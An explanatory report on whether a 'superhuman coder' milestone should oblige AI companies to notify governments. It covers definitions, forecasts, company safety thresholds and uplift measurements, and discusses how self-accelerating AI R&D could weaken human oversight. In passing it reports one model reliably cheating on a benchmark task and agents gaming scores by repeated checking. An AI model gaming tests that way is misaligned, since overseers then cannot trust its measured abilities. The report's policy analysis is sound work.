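# Superhuman coding agents as a trigger for warning governments about AI self-acceleration

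## Why would a government want to know about a superhuman coding agent?

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects computer code over many steps with little human help. The companies that make the most capable AI systems sell these agents, and their own staff use them to build the next generation of models. If agents become good enough at the software part of that work, they could help build their successors faster, and AI progress could speed up sharply while few people outside the company knew. One possible safeguard is to require a company to warn a government body once it has a superhuman coder, roughly an AI system that can do every coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply.

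### What a coding agent does

An agent consists of a model, the trained system that produces text and code, and a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives the model tools, a memory, the chance to retry and sometimes helper agents. Given a goal, the model reads the relevant files and writes a change. The scaffold runs the changed code and returns the result, and the model reads any error messages and tries again. In 2023 people mostly copied short snippets from a chatbot into a text editor. By mid-2026, agents ran code themselves and handed hours of work to other agents, according to *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.

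The essay describes a case at the company in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and the company estimated that the work would normally take two to three days.

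The scaffold, meaning the tools around a model, matters to anyone who wants to know what a company has. The same model can do much more with a better scaffold, so a company could pass a coding milestone with no new model to announce.

### Coding and research judgement

Building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes a lot of software. Researchers need code to run experiments, such as comparing two ways of training a small model. Training a large model takes infrastructure that keeps thousands of chips working together and recovers when some fail. Data pipelines collect, filter and generate training data, and evaluation code measures what the finished model can do.

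*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes the work of research engineers from that of research scientists. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and gather datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power.

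The scientists' tasks call for research judgement, the skill of choosing questions and experiments worth pursuing and reading ambiguous results. Coding skill gets the chosen experiments run correctly. Anthropic describes the difference as one of seniority. A new employee gets a task such as repairing a broken export button, a more experienced one has to find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. In mid-2026 the company judged that Claude could work out its own method for a loosely specified problem but was still much worse than people at choosing goals.

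Engineering and research overlap. Evaluation includes both, since writing the software for a test is engineering and deciding what the test should measure is research.

### The feedback loop

AI R&D is the research and engineering by which companies build and improve AI systems. Self-acceleration means that AI systems speed up the AI R&D that produces the next, stronger AI systems. When it starts with coding, the argument runs in a circle:

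1. A better coding agent takes over more of a company's software work and does it faster.
2. Staff can set up, run and analyse more experiments in the same time.
3. More experiments turn up better training methods, data and code, and these go into a better model.
4. The company puts the new model into its coding agents, and the circle starts again from a higher level.

The last step is the best supported. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can put an improved AI system to work on its own R&D almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Their group includes staff of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

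The inference from faster code to faster experiments is less certain, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes 60% of a research project's time and agents make it ten times faster. The project then takes 46% of its old time, so it runs a little over twice as fast, and even instant coding would make it only two and a half times as fast. This limit, which comes from the parts that have not sped up, is known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, since people there now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, examined what the company's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 implied for research. In all of Kwa's models, coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output, but the gain was well below eightfold. Kwa noted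 that others at METR disagreed with the assumptions.

Getting from more experiments to better models depends on things that coding agents do not supply. Experiments need computing power, so even perfectly written ones have to wait for chips, and large training runs can take three months or more. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and most of the formal argument concerns this problem. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a quantity called r, the returns to research effort, which compares the growth of an automated research workforce with the rising difficulty of further improvements. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays steady if it is exactly 1, and slows if it is below 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, which other researchers drew from the history of three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in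 the way, AI progress would run ten times faster within about a year and a half.

But r describes a company that has automated all of its AI R&D. With a superhuman coder alone, people would still choose the experiments, so these estimates help show where the feedback loop might lead later but reveal little about the effect of the coding milestone itself. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They did not think productivity gains had reached the level needed for an "intelligence explosion", in which years of AI advances are compressed into months or less, though they thought newer systems were probably getting close.

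Experts disagree about how this will turn out. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (April 2025) summarised a scenario in which coding agents become good enough to substantially boost AI R&D in 2027, and AI far surpasses human ability by early 2028. The forecasters offered it as a fast case, and most of them expected events to take longer. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe expected a similar course. Others expected a plateau, either because some tasks would resist automation or because progress would keep creating new kinds of work that only people could do. The workshop also found that evidence might not settle the disagreement in advance, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence. Those who expect fast progress see a bottleneck as a tooling problem that someone will soon fix, while sceptics see each newly automated task as one of the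 easy ones.

A government has to decide what to do before that argument is settled. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to leave less time to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, weaken human oversight of how companies build AI systems, and give a large advantage to whichever company or state gets there first. Speed does the most harm where defence depends on physical work. AI might help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person. Faster progress could also bring forward medical cures and other benefits, and some participants in the 2025 workshop doubted that skill at AI R&D would carry over quickly to other fields. Even a government that didn't want to slow AI progress would have reason to want to know that an intelligence explosion had begun.

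### Triggers, notices, pauses and licences

A trigger is a defined event or measurement that brings a duty into force. A light duty, such as a notice, requires a company to inform a government body but lets it carry on working. Heavier duties include a pause, which requires the company to stop, and a licence, which requires it to get permission before it starts.

Several American proposals from 2026 would do more than require companies to notify the government. Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and to have a new agency license the training and deployment of models. Under the bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain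 emergencies. A California bill, described in Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), would limit the share of computing power that the largest companies may devote to self-improvement. It would also require monthly safety reports, which are due on a fixed schedule, unlike a notice triggered by a particular event. No law in force, and no bill made public by early December 2026, appears to use a coding milestone as its trigger.

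Even if the company can carry on, a notice would give an agency a date, a company and a claim to check. Without one, the agency has to watch every company all the time and guess when to look harder. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes a similar rule for states, under which a government would notify the legislature within 72 hours of deploying an autonomous cyber weapon. This would replace an open-ended duty to look for deployments with a bounded duty to respond to a dated notification. The paper also warns that if a written summary is enough to satisfy the duty, companies can comply on paper and disclose little of use.

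The threshold for notifying a government can also be lower than the threshold for a pause, because a false alarm wastes a report and some officials' time, while a mistaken pause could delay work by months. METR suggested graded steps like these in a comment on the US government's AI action plan. It advised officials to prepare rules for reporting, then for outside oversight of safety plans, then for tighter security, each above some threshold. It also advised them to measure how far AI was already automating R&D inside the leading developers.

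Mandatory notice has drawbacks, however. Some people with government experience at the 2025 workshop praised AI companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that a strict legal duty could give company lawyers more say over what officials hear, and could write into law a list of reportable facts that soon goes out of date.

### Why a government might miss it

Internal use means that a company runs a model for its own work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally used if its work shapes the company's own AI development, even if customers can use the same model. Many other writers reserve the term for models that only the developer can use. The wider definition suits superhuman coding agents better, because an agent that anyone can buy may still be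 building its successor.

Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for AI R&D before releasing them. They expect the gap between internal use and release to grow if automated research becomes a competitive advantage, because a company might then keep its best model to itself for longer. A government that learns about models only when they are released would learn about a superhuman coding agent after the company had been using it for some time, or never, if the company chose not to release it.

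Outside testing has the same weakness, because much of it covers models already available to the public. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's most recent survey of the relevant skills, tested public models. Access to unreleased models is newer and requires the companies' agreement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. In the autumn, METR studied the pace of AI R&D at Anthropic with unusually wide access. METR published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic first redacted most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

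Voluntary disclosure by companies does not fill the gap. Toner and colleagues say it is patchy because collecting the information takes effort, some of it is commercially sensitive, and a company may prefer figures that appeal to investors. Existing law touches on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues found that neither California's statute nor the European Union's code of practice specifies what developers must disclose about it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, raises the possibility that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

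### Measurement, timing and prediction

To be a good trigger, a coding milestone must first be measurable. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure as they improve. *The Closing Window*, which favours mandatory reporting, concedes that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, often miss important skills, making clear red lines hard to draw.

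The milestone also has to come early enough for officials to act on it. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks of AI R&D from engineering at the bottom to setting research strategy at the top, and they suspect that little evidence about the top tasks will appear until shortly before full automation. Coding is at the bottom, so a notice triggered by a superhuman coding agent could reach officials in time.

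Superhuman coding might not speed up AI research much, because review, computing power or research judgement could still limit how quickly a company improves its models. Officials who had prepared for an acceleration that never came might take the next warning less seriously.

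## What exactly counts as a superhuman coder?

A company can report a superhuman coder only if it can tell when it has one, and "much faster and more cheaply" is too vague to help much. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the research behind the AI 2027 scenario, gives a stricter, numerical definition because the forecast required a milestone precise enough to put a date on. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote it for other forecasters, who can tolerate some ambiguity in borderline cases, and nobody has yet had to enforce the wording.

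### The definition, clause by clause

Lifland and Jurkovic count an AI system as a superhuman coder if a company could meet all of these conditions with it:

1. The agents run on 5% of the company's computing budget.
2. There are 30 times as many agents as the company has human research engineers.
3. On average, each agent finishes the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.
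4. The agents can do this in any human researcher's area of expertise.

Coding here means carrying out experiments. People can go on supplying the ideas and deciding which ones to pursue first.

The 5% is a forecast of roughly what share of their computing power AI companies would be using for automated research by the time they had a superhuman coder. The company only has to be able to run the agents on that share, so it would still have a superhuman coder if it barely used the system. Whether a system qualifies also depends on how much computing power the company has. If the required number of agents would take up 10% of the computing budget, the system falls short, but it would qualify once the company had doubled its computing power.

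*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion study of what would follow the milestone, allows one agent to use several copies of a model at once, for example by making many attempts in parallel and keeping the best. It projects that the scenario's fictional leading company could run 200,000 copies of a later, stronger system on 5% of its chips, and treats these as equivalent to 50,000 agents.

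The speed condition concerns how long a task takes from start to finish. If a job takes the best engineer six 40-hour weeks, an agent must finish it in eight hours, however fast the model produces text. Kokotajlo and Lifland do not count time spent waiting for experiments to run.

The fourth condition excludes narrow specialists. In practice, different engineers are best at different tasks, and whoever writes the fastest low-level chip code may know little about data pipelines. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's version, the system needs enough breadth to beat other top coders with complementary skills by the same margin.

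The definition is still fairly broad even though it leaves ideas and priorities to people. Kokotajlo and Lifland count running and monitoring experiments as coding, along with writing the code. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that contributed its own estimates to the timelines work, points out that even a single project involves a lot of prioritising. A team of agents told to optimise one small program still has to decide which approach to try first, divide up the work and combine the results.

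### A company with 500 engineers

A company with 500 research engineers would have to be able to run 500 × 30 = 15,000 agents on 5% of its computing budget. Each agent would have to finish work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, so together they would nominally equal 15,000 × 30 = 450,000 copies of that engineer, or 900 for every research engineer.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland explains that the company has to be indifferent between the AI system and its own workforce after copying every person 30 times and speeding every copy up 30 times, with none of those people using AI. He was correcting the host, who at first thought that the AI agents, 30 times as numerous and 30 times as fast, would together match an ordinary human workforce. On that reading, the 15,000 agents would only have to do the work of the 500 engineers, and the bar would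 be 900 times lower. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a revision of the forecast by the group behind AI 2027, adds that every coder in the copied and sped-up workforce is as competent as the company's best.

The figure of 450,000 is a hypothetical headcount, and an uncertain one, because extra speed helps with every task while extra workers help only when the work can be split up. In a correction added in December 2025, Lifland assumed that a speedup is equivalent to multiplying the workforce by the square of that speedup, so working 30 times faster counts as having 900 times as many people. With 30 copies per engineer, the milestone comes to 27,000 times the original labour, or 13.5 million engineers for the example company.

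Neither total shows how much sooner the company would finish its research. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make the coding in a research project about 100 times faster and progress in AI software about five times faster. Amdahl's law accounts for much of the difference, since the rest of the research would not speed up nearly as much. In the timelines study, Lifland put the speedup at 8.5 times, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 40, and Jurkovic put it at 5.5, with a range from 2 to 20. Even the top of the wider range is far below 900.

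### From a benchmark score to the milestone

An agent can do extremely well on a coding benchmark and still be far from meeting this definition. Lifland and Jurkovic tried to list the remaining gaps. They started from RE-Bench, METR's set of automatically scored AI R&D tasks, such as making code run faster or training a small language model to answer questions. People had up to eight hours for each task, and the median human score after eight hours was 0.66. Lifland and Jurkovic set their starting point at a score of 1.5, which beats about 95% of the human attempts and is what they estimated the best person could average. They dropped two of the seven tasks, one because a model could succeed by luck and the other because one model reliably cheated.

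Tasks at that level involve changing about 250 lines of code, with a clearly stated goal and a score available on request. Six gaps separate these tasks from the daily work of an AI company, and the forecasters added a seventh for anything they had overlooked. Each gap has a test, and an agent that passes one must keep the abilities that the earlier tests required.

| Gap | Test for having crossed it | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
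|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Completes a wide variety of AI R&D software projects that take people about a month, changing up to 10,000 lines in files totalling up to 20,000, with clear instructions and tests, 80% of the time, at human cost and speed | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | Does month-long projects that change more than 20,000 lines in files totalling more than 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
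| No supplied tests | Does the same from a vague, high-level description, without unit tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Does the same across separate projects whose code has to work together, such as a training pipeline, an experiment pipeline and a data analysis pipeline | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised knowledge | Does the same on the exact projects that leading AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
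| Cost and speed | Does the same with 30 times as many agents as human engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | Meets the full definition | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The last three columns hold each forecaster's median guess at the size of the gap, in months of AI progress at the 2024 pace.

The 80% success rate required of a superhuman coder is stricter than it may look. The human time for a task comes from people who finished it, and a team of the same skill with only that long would fail slightly more than half the time. An AI system exactly as well-rounded as the staff could therefore match them with a success rate below 50%. The AI systems of early 2025 were much more uneven. Lifland guessed that one which completed 40% of tasks within human time limits would complete only 45–50% with ten times as long, because most of the tasks it failed were ones it couldn't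 do at all. He might have required more than 90% from such systems, but he settled on 80% because he expected a superhuman coder to be much better at planning and correcting its own mistakes.

The third gap divided the forecasters most. RE-Bench lets an agent check its score at any time, and agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting settings until the score improved. A researcher who asks for "something that tells us why these runs diverge" provides no such score. Lifland thought that an agent able to handle month-long projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback, though he admitted that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly changed real work less than he expected. His 80% range ran from under a month to 45 months. Schwarz was more pessimistic. He argued that if a task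 takes a person six months, the people training an AI system to do it may need about that long to produce examples or check the results.

FutureSearch also doubted that working in a large codebase is just a scaled-up version of working in a small one. Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed that the amount of code an agent can handle doubles at a steady rate. Schwarz and colleagues thought that a 20,000-line change to a 500,000-line codebase might require a new kind of training, with artificial examples of good changes on that scale, which would take time to get right. None of the forecasters expected much difficulty with parallel projects or specialised knowledge. Both overlap with the earlier tests, and companies can usually adapt a capable model to their own code quickly.

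The cost and speed test could delay a warning to governments. A system could pass all five earlier tests at the cost and speed of a person and still not be a superhuman coder. By these guesses, a company might have an agent with all the listed skills six months to a year or more before it had one that met the definition, if progress continued at the 2024 rate. Jurkovic's best guess was that the first such agents would need to become 10 to 100 times cheaper before they cost less per hour than an engineer, although he thought it possible that they would be cheap from the start. A reporting duty that applied only once an agent met the full definition would not require the company to warn the government in the meantime. The AI Futures Project has since changed its headline forecast to the automated coder, a weaker milestone that is about replacing a company's engineers and does not require the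 thirtyfold margins.

### What a company could measure and what it would have to judge

Computing power is the easiest part to measure. A company knows how much it has and can test how many agents 5% of it would support. It can also time an agent on a task. An outside agency could check these figures if it had access to the company's records.

Lifland and Jurkovic base the headcount on research engineers, but Kokotajlo and Lifland base it on researchers. If the example company employed 1,000 researchers in all, the second definition would require 30,000 agents instead of 15,000. A company could also lower the requirement by shrinking. If it let 300 of its 500 engineers go because AI had taken over their work, it would need only 6,000 agents to qualify. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid this by using the number of staff the company would have had if it had never automated any research, as projected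 in 2025. That number has to be estimated, since it isn't on any payroll.

The definition doesn't specify which average it means by "on average," and the choice can determine whether a company has reached the milestone. Suppose ten tasks would each take the best engineer a day, and an agent does nine of them 60 times faster and the tenth at the same speed. The average of its ten speedups is about 54, which is above the threshold of 30. But the engineer would need ten days for the whole batch and the agent would need 1.15, so the agent is less than nine times faster overall.

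The phrase "any coding task" is even harder to apply. The short definition covers any coding task that the best engineer does, but the full definition uses an average across tasks, and according to a footnote in the takeoff study, the system might not be faster and cheaper at every task. Under a strict reading, one task on which the system falls short could delay a notice indefinitely. Elsewhere, Lifland and Jurkovic describe the required quality as doing as good a job overall as all of a company's programmers combined. That is probably closer to what they meant, but only someone who knows the work could judge it. Identifying the "best engineer" also takes judgment. A company would have to name the person or people, choose their tasks, and find a way to assess how well they work without AI, which few engineers now want to give up.

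Standard tests cannot replace these judgements. In 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic noted that no existing benchmark could show whether an agent had crossed their gaps, because agents would already have reached the top score on every relevant one. They also tried to translate the milestone into a time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six weeks of work on an extended version of METR's tasks. Lifland's estimate was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. He had raised it because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and because the people who set the human times were competent but often unfamiliar with the code. In the 2026 interview he still said people disagreed wildly about how capable such a system would have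 to be.

### Why it might bring research judgement with it

The definition does not require research judgement, but Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the first superhuman coder would have at least as much of it as the median researcher at a leading AI company. Kokotajlo and Lifland give some reasons why coding skill and research judgement might arrive together. Engineers and researchers both benefit from making plans, revising them and noticing when an approach has stalled, and a great engineer may differ from a great scientist mainly in what they know. Training in one skill could also improve the other. People have also been poor at predicting which skills will be hard to automate.

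The list of gaps gives some support to this view. An agent that can turn a vague request into a month of sound work across several projects already makes many of the choices that people associate with research. Kokotajlo later looked for the same link in the AI Futures Project's revised model. With his settings, AI systems reached the median researcher's judgement at about the time they made coding ten times faster. This is only a check for consistency, since the model uses its makers' own estimates.

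Estimates of the first superhuman coder's research judgement vary. A footnote in the timelines study projects it to be around the 80th percentile of researchers, with a 20% chance that it already equals or beats that of the best researchers. The takeoff study, published the same month, uses the 25th percentile. None of these numbers is based on a measurement of research judgement.

The difference would matter a good deal to officials. If the coder's judgement were at the 25th percentile, a notice about coding would arrive while people still chose the experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland also gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already match, or very nearly match, the best human researchers at everything. In that case, the company could already automate all of its AI research by the time the government received the notice.

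## Should the trigger ask whether AI can replace engineers or how much it speeds them up?

A superhuman coder is defined by what AI agents could do in place of a company's engineers. A government could instead require a notice once agents had sped up the engineers, or AI development as a whole, by a set amount. Researchers and AI companies have written tests of both kinds. The choice matters because a company can meet one kind of test while falling well short of the other.

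### Replacing the engineers

The AI Futures Project's automated coder milestone tests only whether AI can replace engineers. A company reaches the milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition sets no limit on computing power. People may still choose the experiments, because the project treats research judgement as a separate skill that AI systems automate later.

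*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) sets a lower threshold, following a two-day workshop with 20 participants from research, industry, civil society and government. An AI company reaches Threshold One when losing access to AI agents would reduce its software R&D productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers would. Software R&D here includes machine-learning experiments, infrastructure and security engineering.

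A company can reach Threshold One before agents can replace anyone, even though both definitions mention layoffs. Suppose a lab has 100 engineers and researchers, and agents make each of them three times as productive but can do nothing unsupervised. Taking the agents away would reduce the lab's output by two-thirds, while laying off 50 people and keeping the agents would reduce it by half. The lab has therefore reached Threshold One, as has any lab whose agents more than double what its people get done. An even smaller speedup would be enough if the lab would lay off its 50 weakest people, which the definition does not rule out. But the same lab is far from having an automated coder. Its agents produce nothing without engineers, so it would always rather give up the agents than its engineers, however much the agents speed people up.

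Clymer and colleagues did not intend Threshold One to trigger a warning. They call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". At Threshold One they ask only that a company understand how it trains and tests its systems and be able to catch agents misusing its computing power. They advise alerting home governments to emerging catastrophic risks at Threshold Two. A company reaches that threshold when agents could rapidly improve AI systems to the point of causing catastrophes, for instance within a year, with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training.

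### How companies word their thresholds

AI companies' own safety policies contain both kinds of test. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), its successor *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Policy | Replacement | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | AI can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | One year brings as much progress as two average years did between 2018 and 2024 |
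| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than five times the cost | "Double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" (Critical level) | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a "mid-career research engineer assistant" (High level), or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months (Critical level) |

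OpenAI's High level expresses speedup in units of staff. It compares researchers who have AI with the same researchers in 2024, a baseline that becomes harder to reconstruct every year as fewer people work the way they did then. OpenAI requires stricter security at the High level, and at the Critical level it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

The two companies' acceleration thresholds also differ widely. Tripling the rate of progress would exceed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold acceleration. OpenAI's wording may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

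Google DeepMind also frames the risk in terms of speedup. In a passage from its 2025 policy that Clymer and colleagues quote, the company describes the risk as the misuse of "models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress". The passage gives no figure for how much acceleration would count.

### From a junior researcher to the pace of progress

Anthropic's wording has changed the most. It added a threshold for AI R&D in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. The upper one, AI R&D-5, concerned the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that the effective computing power behind the world's best model had grown by a factor of about 35 a year between 2018 and 2024, which is the product of 4.2 for computing power used in training, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms and 3 for improvements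 after training. Two years of such growth in a single year would be a factor of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000.

Under that policy, Anthropic voluntarily promised to notify a US government body whenever a model needed stronger protection against theft than the company's baseline. A model that could replace a junior researcher needed such protection, so passing a replacement test would have led to a government notice. The governance commitments in Version 3.4 do not include this promise.

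The junior-researcher test became hard to apply as models improved. At first, Anthropic could treat a model as below both thresholds if it could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out now required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". A rewritten policy took effect two weeks later. One of its tests was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

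Readers could take that phrase to mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or what researchers get done. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress, which is more demanding because doubling research labour does not double progress. In the current policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold combined gain, so a year at double the rate would bring a gain of about 81-fold.

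The July revision addressed the case in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose the normal gain is ninefold a year, but growth in chips and new ideas slows until a company could manage only a threefold gain without AI. If AI restores the ninefold gain, it has doubled the rate of progress, since two successive threefold gains make nine, but an outside observer would see the same pace as before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet its threshold, which is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, whereas here the existing trend may continue. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

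The present wording requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the speedup. Expected progress can count, and Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold on that basis, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

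Anthropic kept a replacement test, but in 2025 the AI had to match one junior employee and now it has to match the entire research staff. Anyone relying on that test alone would be warned much later than before.

### Measuring a speedup

Uplift is how much more people get done with AI than without it. The cleanest way to measure it is a randomised trial, and METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. On average, the developers' estimates of how AI affected their working time were too favourable to AI by about 40 percentage points. The result is weak evidence about tools later than those of early 2025, but the gap between estimated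 and measured effects still casts doubt on self-reports.

The follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial. METR (2026) reported results in February from more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

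The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

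When developers hold back tasks from a trial, it can miss much of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total for all ten from 110 hours to 83, a saving of about 25%. If the developer holds back the tenth task, the trial will find a saving of only 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. As agents improve, developers will hold back more tasks, so the method will become less reliable as governments' need for the answer grows.

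METR has considered several fixes. It could run shorter trials and pay more, or set the tasks itself, as most earlier studies did. It could also assign each developer to use AI either always or never, which would stop people from picking tasks but make recruitment harder and the results less precise. None of these would be easy inside an AI company, where a few months without agents would cost far more than any participant's fee.

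Surveys avoid the refusals because nobody has to give anything up. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, how AI had changed their work. The survey asked separately about speed, meaning how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much useful work people produced with AI compared with without it. The median respondent reported being three times as fast, but the median reported value was only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on how METR worded the question.

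The two can differ because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster. Suppose a researcher spends four days of the week on ordinary work that AI does not affect, and on the fifth uses AI to build a dashboard that would have taken six days by hand. The week's output would have taken ten days without AI, so the speedup is twofold. But if the dashboard is worth no more than one day of ordinary work, the researcher could have produced just as much value by skipping it and doing ordinary work all week. Value is more relevant to a government worried about faster AI progress, but it is harder for people to judge.

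METR itself gives several reasons for doubt. Its staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group it examined. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could look at the published work of two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

One of METR's value questions is close to a replacement test. Respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their teams would need to hire to replace them. Under the arithmetic for Threshold One, a lab staffed by typical respondents would have been close to the threshold in the spring of 2026, but whether it had crossed would have depended on which of METR's questions its staff had answered.

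### Two companies on which the tests disagree

Suppose an AI company has 500 engineers, and its agents make each of them ten times as productive. The agents can't work out what a project needs or notice when a result is wrong, so every job still requires an engineer at the start and the end. The company would lose 90% of its engineering output without the agents and all of it without the engineers. It does not have an automated coder, and its models cannot substitute for its research staff. Yet it passed Threshold One long ago, and the pace of its AI progress may have doubled.

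This may be roughly where Anthropic stood in late 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Researchers would have to work about four to nine times faster to double the pace, because staff time is only one input. To sustain it, they might now need to be about ten times faster, because they use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra calls this figure very uncertain but notes that Anthropic staff informally put their own speedup at about twelve times. In Cotra's picture, AI gives each researcher the equivalent of ten days for every calendar day, rather than a team of ten, so the researchers are as indispensable as ever.

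A replacement test would therefore miss more if the speedup before full automation is larger. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast for full automation of coding by about three to five years, largely because it now expected smaller speedups along the way. If that were right, little acceleration would occur before the replacement test was met, and officials could wait for it. METR took the other possibility more seriously, objecting in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's argument in the February 2026 risk report left out substantial acceleration before full automation. Cotra's figures support this objection if they are even roughly right.

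A second company might have agents that do all of its coding without help. It could lay off its engineers without losing anything, so it has an automated coder. But coding used to take only 20% of the time on its research projects, and the rest still goes to waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. Even instant coding makes the projects only 1.25 times as fast, so the pace of its AI progress is nowhere near double. Going back to coding by hand would cut its output by a fifth. That is probably less than it would lose by laying off half of its engineers and researchers, so it may not even have reached Threshold One.

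The junior-researcher test that Anthropic used in 2025 could have gone wrong in the same way. An agent might do everything expected of a new recruit, from routine experiments to fixing small bugs, yet hardly change how fast the company improved its models.

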